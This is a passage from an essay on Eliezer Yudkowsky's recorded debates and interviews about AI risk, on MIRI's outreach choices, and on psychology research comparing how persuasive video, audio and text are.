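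He was arguing about where the next hour or dollar should go, so he had to show that more money for the Institute would make a disaster less likely, not that art was worthless. His case for the money rested mostly on his confidence in the Institute's new president, Michael Vassar, and an opponent would probably have pressed him on that.

Another reader asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, "with confidence intervals", and who would build it. Yudkowsky said he had no idea when, and that making up numbers would be "pulling things out of thin air". He said only that he wasn't acting as though he expected to die tomorrow, or as though the world could safely wait until 2050. Four months earlier he had given Aaronson a range of one to ten decades. He was more willing to rank the likely builders, and put start-ups and other commercial projects first (companies have since built the leading systems),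 then universities, then the military.

A third questioner asked whether approximate methods had any future in AI. Yudkowsky thought they might yield useful data, but he also thought that building a safe self-improving AI would take a precise theory. Such a machine might modify itself a billion times, and its goals would have to survive every change. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting them, the chance of their surviving all billion would be about 37 per cent. This is a strong argument for precision if errors are permanent, but a weaker one if the AI or its makers can find and fix them.

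He also said that a safe AI wouldn't need a country's worth of computing power, because understanding mattered more than size. Developers have since built very capable systems with enormous computing power and no precise theory of how they work. This is evidence against his view of how people would build powerful AI, but not against his warning that AI built without such a theory would be unsafe.

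Yudkowsky's answer about Hanson best shows the limits of the method. A reader asked what he would do if Omega, an all-knowing being from thought experiments, told him that Hanson was right and he was wrong. Yudkowsky took "the liberty of reinterpreting this question" and imagined instead that Omega had told him his work on Friendly AI was worse than useless. He said he would publish a retraction and might end up as a programmer who wrote science fiction as a hobby. The answer was candid, but it did not say what someone worried about AI should do in the future Hanson expected, and Hanson, who would surely have objected, was not in the room.

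Because readers voted on the questions, the ones chosen tended to be those that many regulars shared, and they reflected curiosity about Yudkowsky as well as doubts about his advice. Some were questions an outsider would have been unlikely to think of, such as what progress he had made on Friendly AI in the past year. He answered that he and a colleague had stated one problem precisely but hadn't solved it. Readers could vote for a hard question but couldn't follow up when the filmed answer missed the point, whereas a live opponent looks for the weakest point in an argument and keeps pressing it, whether or not anyone else is interested.

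### Hanson's question

Hanson asked in the thread why most academic experts in related fields who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not agree with his main claims. Yudkowsky replied in writing, "Who's considered my main arguments besides you?" That may be why the question isn't among the thirty he later answered on video.

Hanson pointed to a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, which had recently expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't particularly looked into the panel. He suspected that its members had made a snap judgement without analysing each part of the problem. He named Chalmers's Summit talk as an example of an outsider doing this properly, and said he would have owed Chalmers a serious reply if Chalmers had reached a different conclusion.

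Hanson thought it was hubris for Yudkowsky to treat the future of AI as his own field and the world's leading AI researchers as outsiders. Yudkowsky replied that experts should give their reasons, and that he could address new arguments when someone presented them.

One commenter then accused Yudkowsky of making sure that this would never happen. The commenter said he had not written up his key arguments compactly, in standard terminology, and submitted them to standard journals, and had not asked any of the experts for their reasons. The commenter thought it looked like a status contest in which each side waited for the other to approach first.

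Yudkowsky called this "slightly silly". He didn't expect such people to pay him any attention unless he made a huge effort, and perhaps not even then. If the panel member Eric Horvitz asked, Yudkowsky would direct him to a chapter Yudkowsky had written for Bostrom's book and organise the relevant blog posts for him.

The chapter partly answers the complaint about publishing, but another commenter doubted that any academic would read all those posts. The complaint about not asking is harder to answer. Emailing a panel member would have taken Yudkowsky little effort, and the reply might have shown whether the panel had reasons he hadn't considered. He was right that a famous name is no substitute for an argument, but he couldn't know without asking that the experts had no good arguments.

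Other readers turned the question on Hanson, who believed in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Most biologists disagreed with him, and one reader suggested that they too had hardly thought about the subject. Hanson accepted the comparison, but said the problem was how an outsider could tell which contrarians were right. He had already asked Yudkowsky to describe how his disagreement with the AI experts would look to an intelligent stranger who couldn't follow the details. Another commenter, Joshua Fox, suggested talking to some of the sceptical experts, either privately or in a public dialogue like the one with Aaronson.

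## Who watched and listened, and what followed

Public dialogues like the one Fox suggested took place, but it is surprisingly hard to find out how many people watched them.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives the most detailed figures, but they are mostly about websites. MIRI's old site averaged 14,843 unique visitors a month from July 2012 to February 2013. The new site averaged 28,613 a month from its launch in March 2013 until the end of the year. The newsletter had 9,152 subscribers in January 2013 and 10,024 in late December. MIRI's Facebook page had about 5,000 "likes" by 2 January 2014, though MIRI thought the number was artificially high and didn't know why.

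MIRI also gave six talks for general audiences in 2013, at places such as Stanford, Oxford and Facebook. It guessed from memory that about 195 people came in all. The 2007 Summit alone had drawn about 1,000.

The book that contains the transcript of the recorded Jane Street debate was downloaded at least 1,240 times in the last four months of 2013, counting only downloads through links from MIRI's site. Most of the book is the older blog exchange, so we can't tell how many people got as far as the live debate.

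MIRI's review has no figures for the Summit videos, the podcasts or the Bloggingheads conversations. View counts from the time are hard to find for Bloggingheads, and the total on a video page today would include later views. MIRI (2013) said that its outreach, particularly the Summit, had brought its mission to "thousands of people", which is a plausible but very rough estimate that covers much more than video.

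Comment threads are a poor substitute for viewing figures. One commenter in the argument about Lanier admitted they had not watched the video, partly because of a slow dial-up connection. Most people who watch something never write about it. Even among respondents to Less Wrong's 2012 reader survey, nearly half had never posted or commented on the site.

### How readers found Less Wrong

Those surveys are the best evidence of how people arrived. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey* counts 166 responses in May 2009, 1,090 in December 2011 and 1,195 in December 2012.

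The 2009 write-up, *Survey Results*, reports what people believed but not how they found the site. Of the 114 who had an opinion about the Singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. The audience at Jane Street split almost evenly, though on a milder claim. Less Wrong readers are therefore probably a poor guide to what strangers thought of the recordings.

*2011 Survey Results* does report how people arrived, and the 2012 survey asked again.

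| How people arrived | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Already there from Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| A link on another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 18.0% | 22.1% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| A search engine | 8.8% | not reported |

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry thinks like a scientist. It brought in nearly 200 of the people who answered in 2011.

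Neither write-up has a category for videos or podcasts. In 2011, the routes in the table, plus one person who had heard of the site in a class, account for 975 of the 1,090 responses. The other 115 people gave some other answer or none. Even if all of them had found the site through a recording, which is very unlikely, recordings would account for only about a tenth of respondents.

This doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Someone who discovered Yudkowsky through the Lanier conversation in 2008 and began reading Overcoming Bias would probably be counted in the top row of the table. Eighteen people came from Muehlhauser's blog, Common Sense Atheism, more than from any other blog respondents named, and some of them may have started with his podcast.

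In *how did you come to find lesswrong*, a discussion from about the same time, readers described more of the steps that led them to the site. One went from EconTalk to Overcoming Bias to Less Wrong, which is the clearest case of a podcast bringing in a reader. Another followed links to the speakers' websites after a web cartoonist mentioned attending a Singularity Summit, and liked Yudkowsky's best. A third discovered Less Wrong through Aaronson's blog, looked at a couple of things and left, and came back only when a friend recommended the Sequences, the long series of posts that Yudkowsky had begun on Overcoming Bias.

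Bloggingheads doesn't come up in these accounts, although the site cuts some of them short. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar pattern when he asked readers how they first became interested in rationality. In *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, he remarked that many seemed to share the experience of finding Overcoming Bias.

Talking to people in person didn't always work much better. One reader met Yudkowsky at a gathering for young people interested in cryonics, where Yudkowsky kept encouraging everyone to look at his writing on rationality. As far as the reader knew, nobody else there did.

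### New readers from Bloggingheads

The Lanier conversation brought at least one new person to Overcoming Bias. The viewer who had expected to sympathise with Lanier commented that they were a first-time visitor from Bloggingheads.tv. This viewer or another told Yudkowsky in a comment to count them as a regular reader from then on.

Another newcomer seems to have shared little of Yudkowsky's worry. The commenter had been looking through the blog's posts on the future and on disasters, and asked whether an energy shortage or a nuclear war might stop AI research before it got anywhere. Somebody replied with a paper that cited another one on people's bias towards predicting catastrophes. The commenter agreed that the bias exists, but was still more concerned with designing "a benevolent agrarian revolution" than with the Singularity.

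The viewer whom Lanier had made more sympathetic to AI researchers still wanted to hear somebody defend the timescale, because it could be ten years or a few thousand and didn't seem "decidable". Aaronson raised the same problem with Yudkowsky nine months later.

So the conversation could make people curious without persuading them of much. That may be all one should expect from an hour of video, and curious people can then read the arguments.

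It also put people off. One viewer found the session boring, and another, twenty minutes in, wished that Lanier's connection would fail so that Yudkowsky could talk by himself. When Yudkowsky asked whom he should talk to next, one of his own readers, derekz, told him that he didn't come across very well. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky tended to ignore the substance of what the other person said, which made him look evasive, and that he often seemed pompous when he meant to be confident. The reader suggested asking neutral people for specific advice.

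Another reader, loqi, defended Yudkowsky, arguing that when someone says something incoherent, you have to ask what it means, and if the explanation is no better, you have lost the time it took. Someone who keeps asking, on this view, ends up just letting the other person talk. This fairly describes parts of the Lanier conversation, but it doesn't explain why people had a similar complaint about Yudkowsky when he talked to Aaronson, who was clear.

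These comments show that a recording could win a reader or annoy one, but not how often either happened. One new regular reader would be a good result for an hour's talk with an audience of 500, but a bad one with an audience of 50,000. The commenters had also taken the trouble to visit Yudkowsky's blog, so the comments leave out anyone who was only mildly interested or who closed the video after five minutes.

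One regular reader described how particular blog posts "clicked into place" as answers to nearly everything Horgan and Lanier said. Newcomers, who had not read those posts, had to judge Yudkowsky by what he said in the hour.

### How the videos spread

Bloggers did much of the distribution, and viewers could help by linking to short clips. The viewer who wanted to hear about the timescale linked to a 78-second clip of the Lanier conversation to make a point about Lanier's standards of evidence.

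Reetz found the same conversation halfway down the page of the Future Salon, a discussion group for futurists, and shared it in *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off*. He opened with "Hey all (?)", so he may not have been sure he had any readers. He summarised each man's position before giving the link.

Reetz recommended the video and thought it could be the basis of a graduate thesis, but he didn't share Yudkowsky's concern. In another post he called the fear of hostile AI paranoid and was shocked to find it among AI researchers. He argued that complicated systems survive by looking after the complexity around them, so a very intelligent machine would want to keep people happy as collaborators. He thought he might even love being the slave of a sufficiently creative one. His argument assumes that people are the kind of complexity the machine needs, which Salamon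 questioned in her Summit talk.

Each blog or programme also had its own audience. Bloggingheads was best known for politics, and Yudkowsky posted the Lanier link three days before the 2008 presidential election. Some commenters were soon arguing about whether Obama or John McCain would expand the government more. Gelman's readers were interested in statistics, and his announcement, *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, received one comment, about the lighting. Aaronson's readers began discussing chess and search engines, EconTalk attracted people interested in economics, and Danaylov's listeners already liked futurism.

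Sceptics and atheists may have been a more promising audience. Yudkowsky spoke about rationality, rather than AI, at the 2011 Skepticon, a conference of the atheist movement. In the discussion of how people found Less Wrong, the conference's organiser reported that the crowd was just over 1,100. She had overheard a woman tell him that his talk felt like a "next step" in her development as a freethinker, and thought this was one of the better places to look for new readers.

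### Choosing opponents

Yudkowsky let his audience help choose the people he talked to. In the post with the Lanier link, he invited Bloggingheads speakers who read Overcoming Bias to contact him or the producers if they had something to discuss with him. Several people suggested Wright, and one commenter recommended Wilkinson, who was good at explaining a thinker's views fairly before criticising them. Wilkinson and Yudkowsky talked early the next year.

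When Yudkowsky asked again in 2009, he got 163 comments. Dennett and Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, seem to have had the most votes, with 21 each. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, had 20, and Hanson had 19.

The reader who suggested Dennett wanted him and Yudkowsky to debate whether there was more than a 5 per cent chance of smarter-than-human AI within the century, and expected one of them to change his mind if they debated for long enough. Dennett had said that the Singularity was possible in principle but not plausible in the near future, and he seemed to have read Kurzweil but not Yudkowsky. The motion would have made both men argue about probabilities, although Dennett could have agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent and still thought that AI was far away.

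Readers disagreed about the purpose of a debate. One suggested Adams partly because he was funny and, in their view, surprisingly clueless about science. Someone asked whether Adams and Yudkowsky would just talk past each other, since a debate is useful only if it resolves something. Another reader thought the best conversations would be with people who shared most of Yudkowsky's views but disagreed with him about something critical. Others had heard enough from philosophers, economists and computer scientists and wanted to hear from physicists, biologists and chemists.

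One reader proposed the rock musician Andrew W.K., writing that he would let Yudkowsky reach "well beyond your geek readership" to crowds of young graduates waiting for the next movement to join. Another reader couldn't tell whether this was a joke. The reader derekz would have liked Yudkowsky to discuss safety with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but admitted that the conversation might not interest a broad audience.

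Nearly everyone on the list was a scientist, philosopher or writer, and many were famous for books about the mind or for attacking religion. The readers mostly wanted to reach people like themselves, who already enjoyed arguing about those subjects. This was a sensible way to find new readers for Less Wrong but a less obvious way to reach the people who would build AI, though a few readers named AI researchers.

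One of these was Marcus Hutter, who worked on the mathematical theory of AI. Yudkowsky said it would have been a great suggestion, except that the two had just talked for an hour at a workshop in Canberra and had said most of what they had to say to each other. Viewers hadn't been at the workshop, so he seems to have wanted these conversations to be useful to him as well as to an audience.

### Workshops instead of an audience

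By the middle of 2012, when it began negotiating the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, the Institute had provisionally decided to do less outreach. It would have kept running the conference if the sale had failed. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits most of its outreach and education in 2012 to the Summit and the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught people to reason better and had become a separate organisation. By early 2013, MIRI had handed over both of its main outreach channels.

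That April, MIRI said it was putting less effort into outreach because it wasn't clear that more would do much good, and because research groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, were now talking to the public about AI. MIRI would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, mainly through small workshops. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a new result in logic. Later ones would cost only about $5,000 each.

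Mathematics also let MIRI get help from people it hadn't persuaded, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented within hours.

By the end of the year MIRI was more confident that it had been right. Its talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had led to some donations. It had no specific evidence that its talks at universities and companies had done more than keep it in touch with existing supporters. When someone new donated or did useful research, MIRI's reviewer usually asked how they had first found its work. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences.

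This is better evidence than the reader surveys, because the reviewer traced each person's account back to their first contact. It suggests that recordings weren't the main way people first came to the subject by 2013. But it covers only people who went on to help, so it can't show how many others had read the story or watched a video. A popular story will produce many supporters even if it persuades only a tiny fraction of its readers.

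MIRI's explanation was that the subject had attracted the wrong audience. In the early years, Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people about the dangers of AI, which attracted people who were interested in future technology but not especially good at reasoning. When he made basic arguments, they replied with whatever the words brought to mind. So he wrote about rationality, which attracted people who wanted to think better, and MIRI found them more likely to do something useful when told about AI.

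The story's reach was also easier to measure than a video's. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters, which ended partway through chapter 17. That chapter then got far more visits online than the chapters around it, and MIRI guessed that the paperbacks were sending 100 to 400 people a month to the website.

On 27 October 2013, according to MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with three outsiders: Jacob Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky says his tactics were to hold research workshops and leave community growth to CFAR as far as possible. He wanted a community that would do research more than one that would influence others.

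Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was attracting the right people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also said that if AI developers build safety in from the beginning, researchers have the least technical work to do, but "at the cost of much more outreach".

This was a good objection, because Yudkowsky thought safety had to be there from the beginning. He had little hope of making an AI safe by handing results to a project that was about to destroy the world. The people on the project would need to have been far more worried all along than those on any AI project were in 2013. MIRI might have built the AI itself, but Yudkowsky said that it didn't have to be built in MIRI's basement. If it were built anywhere else, somebody would have to persuade the people building it.

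## How speech differed from writing

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky aloud on Bloggingheads.tv in 2008 and in writing for *Scientific American*'s blog network in 2016, so the two interviews offer a natural comparison between speech and writing.

### Horgan's two interviews

The written interview has twenty questions, and the answers vary widely in length. When Horgan asked whether superintelligences would have free will, Yudkowsky answered in ten words: "Yes, but they won't have the illusion of free will." When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky wrote about 1,200 words. Reading that answer aloud would take around eight minutes, a long time to talk without being interrupted.

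He needed the space because the argument has several steps. He first said that an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to a larger one (*k* above 1), and that whether this happens depends on facts about algorithms, not on anyone's motives. He then asked what we should already see if self-improvement were going to fizzle out.

Yudkowsky drew one of his answers from population genetics. A mutation that helps its carriers only very slightly will usually disappear by chance before it can spread. If changes to the brain had brought almost no benefit as human ancestors became cleverer, natural selection could not have kept accumulating them, so he inferred that the benefits had remained worthwhile. This is reasonable evidence about the evolution of intelligence up to the human level, but weaker evidence about intelligence beyond that level.

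Horgan had also complained that the Singularity distracted people from more serious problems. Yudkowsky conceded that if there is no intelligence explosion, his institute's money would have been better spent on mosquito nets. He then described a world in which the nets save children whom nanomachines later kill in their sleep, because nobody had learned to control AI. In brackets, he warned readers that the nanomachines were a vivid detail and that he didn't know whether they would be involved, a caveat that is harder to add in the middle of a conversation.

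Horgan next asked whether Yudkowsky's wife believed in the Singularity. A live opponent might first have challenged Yudkowsky's evidence from computer chess. Writing gave Yudkowsky more room to explain himself, but also an easier time.

The medium only partly explains why the later interview was better. Eight years had passed, and Horgan no longer took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. He asked how the two men's visions differed and printed a list of eleven points. Yudkowsky had also had far more practice. The 2008 dialogue took place five months before his long blog argument with Hanson, and years before he wrote "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the informal paper he referred Horgan's readers to for details.

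### Time to define and correct

Comparing what Yudkowsky said and wrote in the same year is fairer. At Jane Street in June 2011, he said that a very fast mind would live through all the time since Socrates in eight hours, but the correct figure is 21. In a written interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez that year, he wrote that the time since ancient Greece would pass in "less than a day", which is right. He may have checked the sum or just chosen a vaguer phrase.

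Baez also covered definitions before his first question. His introduction quoted Vinge and Kurzweil, mentioned Yudkowsky's three schools of thought, and pointed readers to further reading, including criticisms. Newcomers could catch up there, so Yudkowsky didn't have to devote his opening to Kurzweil, as he did at Jane Street.

Yudkowsky also made a technical admission to Baez's readers that would have been hard to follow by ear. He used the example of Gandhi and the pill to explain why an AI should preserve its own goals, then said that he couldn't turn this into a formal argument. The obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that applies to formal systems at least strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this sentence for every P could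 therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

This matters for a machine that rewrites itself, because it would need to verify that its next version will reason soundly. If the next version uses the same methods of proof, the machine can't verify this just by trusting those methods. Yudkowsky told Baez that he didn't know how to design a self-modifying AI that avoided the problem. A listener has to understand the sentence about P while the speaker moves on, without a reader's chance to reread it.

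The two men still strayed from the subject in writing. Yudkowsky ended that answer by saying he had given Baez plenty to follow up. Baez agreed that the interview should branch like a tree, and picked up a passing remark about bringing order to chaos. This led them to the entropy of probability distributions, and then to why academics care so much about prestige.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) moved more slowly and made more progress. Goertzel was the chairman of Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He and Muehlhauser exchanged dated messages from 13 January into March. Muehlhauser opened with six things they agreed on, including that AGI was likely this century and that making it turn out well would take careful effort.

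Goertzel and Muehlhauser still misunderstood each other. Goertzel said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser pointed out that they had both defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were, so a machine could be highly intelligent by either definition and still have this goal. Goertzel took him to be insisting on one true meaning of the word. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was only a convenience, and offered to drop the word and ask whether a machine that was extremely good at achieving its goals would change this one.

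Seven weeks later, Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the world and revise its goals in light of experience. The dispute over a word then became a question about how capable machines behave. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his answer, and said that Muehlhauser had none for his either. Lanier and Yudkowsky had also needed to clarify their terms, "belief" and "humanist", but had less than an hour and a half to do it.

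Horgan raised a version of the Mickey Mouse question in 2016, when he suggested that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky answered much as Muehlhauser had, writing that an act can be stupid given what someone wants, but that it is a mistake to call their basic wants stupid. Horgan then asked about consciousness.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel could also link to longer arguments and expect each other to read them. Goertzel read the essay in which Muehlhauser's colleagues explained their idea of rationality, and Muehlhauser invited him to criticise a new paper on the intelligence explosion. But people can also use a link to avoid making an argument. Goertzel complained about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone.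 When he asked for the reasons, people told him to study Less Wrong, saying the reasons were implicit in its posts.

Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute should have written up its main positions clearly, and wished somebody had done so ten years earlier. Goertzel mostly agreed with the new paper. But he noticed that it argued only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, which is a much weaker claim than that one almost certainly would. This was their most important disagreement, and neither had stated it so precisely in January.

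### Judging from a transcript

Some of the people who made or watched the recordings saw drawbacks in the format. Zimmer missed being able to strike out his errors, and Hanson found an hour too short. A reader of Hanson's post thought online text chat would be the ideal medium. One viewer of Yudkowsky's conversation with Wilkinson wrote that the video didn't add very much. This viewer would have preferred sound alone, or relevant web pages on the screen instead of two faces.

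Another viewer of that conversation misheard a word and thought Yudkowsky had claimed to be "the first person" to make rationality entirely a matter of quick intuition. He asked whether this made a blog about careful reasoning pointless. Someone else listened again and told him Yudkowsky had been talking about Wilkinson.

A commenter on the Lanier conversation went further, calling video and audio a distraction when thinking about intellectual matters. The commenter recalled research from the 1990s in which "juries" judged more accurately from a transcript than from audio, and more accurately from audio than from video. The commenter couldn't find a reference, but may have been thinking of the debate among lawyers that included Wellborn's *Demeanor* (1991), published in the *Cornell Law Review*.

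*Live Hearings and Paper Trials* (Spottswood, 2011) supports the claim about transcripts, citing a large body of evidence that lying or mistaken witnesses are more likely to deceive judges who watch them than judges who read what they said. An NZ Herald article reports more cautiously that people who try to spot lies gain nothing from seeing a speaker's face and gestures, and do no better than chance. Welty, in *Human Lie Detectors*, quotes a similar conclusion and adds that police officers do little better than anyone else. On either view, jurors would lose nothing by reading testimony instead of watching it, and they should read it if watching misleads them.

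Verdict's *How to Detect a Liar* (2019) explains that this surprises people because a live witness provides much more information than a transcript, including pauses, facial expressions, tears and uncomfortable laughter. Viewers had argued at length about what Lanier's laughter meant, but this research suggests they had little chance of working it out.

However, the jurors had to decide whether a witness was telling the truth, while Lanier and Yudkowsky's audience had to follow an unfamiliar argument and decide whether it was any good. Psychologists have studied something closer to the audience's task in experiments on persuasion.

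### Experiments on medium and persuasion

The most relevant experiment is Chaiken (1975), *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*. In it, an actor playing a law student argued for a company that had refused to pay its workers a Christmas bonus. The 252 students in the study either watched him on videotape, heard only the sound, or had seven minutes, the length of the recording, to read his words.

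Chaiken prepared two versions with the same three arguments. One used plain words and sentences of about 20 words, and the other used unusual words and sentences of about 30. She then measured on a 15-point scale how far the students' opinions differed from those of a group that had read only the background facts.

| Average change of opinion | Video | Audio | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy wording | 4.78 | 3.75 | 2.94 |
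| Difficult wording | 3.02 | 2.32 | 4.73 |

Video worked best with easy wording, and writing worked best with difficult wording. The overall pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance, though some individual differences were too small to be sure of. Readers also recalled an average of 2.37 of the three arguments, while viewers and listeners recalled slightly fewer than two. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes the same pattern in a 1976 paper by Chaiken and Alice Eagly, who had supervised Chaiken's thesis. Stiff and Mongeau suggest that readers did better with difficult material because they could reread what they had missed.

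The argument for an intelligence explosion is difficult, which is a reason to expect it to do better in print. But Chaiken made her message difficult with long sentences and rare words, whereas Yudkowsky's subject was difficult because the ideas were strange. A good speaker can use simpler words and stop to explain. In an earlier experiment that Chaiken reviewed, skilled speakers helped listeners understand hard material, but readers still understood it better.

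Chaiken also had the actor deliver the speech either confidently or hesitantly. Students thought the confident speaker more expert, but he changed their opinions by 3.78 points, compared with 3.40 for the hesitant speaker, a difference that could easily have been chance. Aaronson's readers had complained about how sure of himself Yudkowsky sounded. On this evidence, his confidence may have affected people's opinion of him more than their opinion of his argument.

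Whether people liked him may have mattered more. In 1983 Chaiken and Eagly compared likable and unlikable speakers. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that the likable speaker was more persuasive on video or audio than in print, and that the unlikable one was more persuasive in print. Stiff and Mongeau describe the audio result differently but agree about video and print. Skalski and Tamborini borrowed the procedure for a study of 152 students, who first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or criticised their university. He then argued for an unrelated proposal, that the university should switch to trimesters.

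Lanier was therefore probably more persuasive on video to the many people who found him charming. Yudkowsky might have made a better case in a blog post to people who thought him pompous on video, but readers would still have judged him. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* describes an experiment with a telephone advertisement in which the speaker's likability mattered more in audio and the speaker's expertise mattered more in writing. Yudkowsky had no degree, so more attention to his expertise might have hurt his case.

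The right medium also depends on the audience and the kind of message. Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2009 study in which people with no more than a high-school education remembered news better from television, while people with advanced degrees remembered it better from text. In a 2008 study, informational messages were more persuasive in writing, but personal testimonies were more persuasive in audio. Muehlhauser's story of losing his faith and discovering Good's paragraph might therefore have suited a podcast better than the paragraph itself.

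### Newer evidence on video

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2021 with 7,609 Americans. *MIT News' Is watching believing?* reports that participants repeatedly watched a clip, read a transcript of it, or received nothing. One experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the other 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. People were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it on video rather than in a transcript. Video's advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

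David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that watching a video isn't much more persuasive than reading. But MIT News also reports that the difference between watching and reading was about the same as the difference between reading a transcript and receiving nothing. If this refers to persuasion, as it seems to, video changed people's views about twice as much as text did. The advantage was small in absolute terms because neither medium changed people's minds very much.

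Hendrix (2021) points out in *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive* that the transcripts also described the important images, so they weren't much like ordinary articles. Outside an experiment, people may also notice a video when they would scroll past a page of text. Wittenberg's later dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, found that political videos on Facebook attracted more interest than news articles. But when she let people choose in a controlled experiment, they didn't consistently prefer video. She also found that the effects of both video and text on opinions were still visible several days later.

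These results don't support a rule that serious people should write and avoid cameras. But they come from short clips on familiar political subjects, and an hour-long discussion of whether a machine could improve its own design is far more demanding for a viewer. The experiments also measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they judged the argument well, and a bad argument can persuade someone in any medium.

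The speaker's appearance can have a large effect. In *More than scientists*, a study of videos about climate change, characteristics of the speakers and their surroundings explained over 21 per cent of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act. Older, attractive men filmed in nature did best. Features of the wording, such as the length of the message and of its sentences, explained 3 per cent. Counting words is a poor way to judge the quality of an argument, so these figures don't measure how much looks matter compared with arguments.

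Letting people raise objections may not make dialogue more persuasive. In the recent experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, most of the AI's approaches shifted political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but an exchange with the AI was not demonstrably more persuasive than a single message written for everybody. Viewers of Bloggingheads had less chance to interact than the people in those experiments, since they could only watch somebody else raise objections, which might not be their own.

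### Turning speech into text

Most of these experiments keep the words the same and change only how people receive them. But people also choose different words when they speak. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message (2016)* argues that the choice between speaking and writing affects the topics, structure and tone of what people communicate. A transcript of a dialogue therefore gives readers some of the advantages of text, but not an argument planned as text.

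When MIRI announced the Pigliucci transcript in January 2013, it thanked two volunteers, Ethan Dickinson and Patrick Stevens, but gave no reason for the project. The reasons were probably practical. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, an hour of conversation comes to about 9,000 words, which many people can read in under forty minutes. Readers can also search a transcript for a particular claim and quote it exactly. MIRI itself referred to the Aaronson conversation in one of its articles, and Pigliucci's critic used a transcript to quote the photosynthesis argument before answering it.

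Readers of a transcript can stop and reread, which may be why Chaiken's students coped better with difficult wording on paper. A transcript can also settle disputes about who said what, such as the one over "the first person" in the Wilkinson conversation. But it can't supply the definitions that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky never agreed on, or the links and second thoughts that Yudkowsky could include in his answers to Horgan. It also preserves slips, such as Yudkowsky's mention of eight hours since Socrates in the Jane Street debate.

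A transcript mainly omits what viewers had argued about: Lanier's laughter, the look on Yudkowsky's face, and how impatient Yudkowsky sounded. Readers learn less about what the encounter was like, but the omission may help them assess the claims. A reader of the Aaronson transcript can see that Yudkowsky's estimate ran from one decade to ten, without hearing the tone that made some of Aaronson's readers think Yudkowsky was certain of everything.
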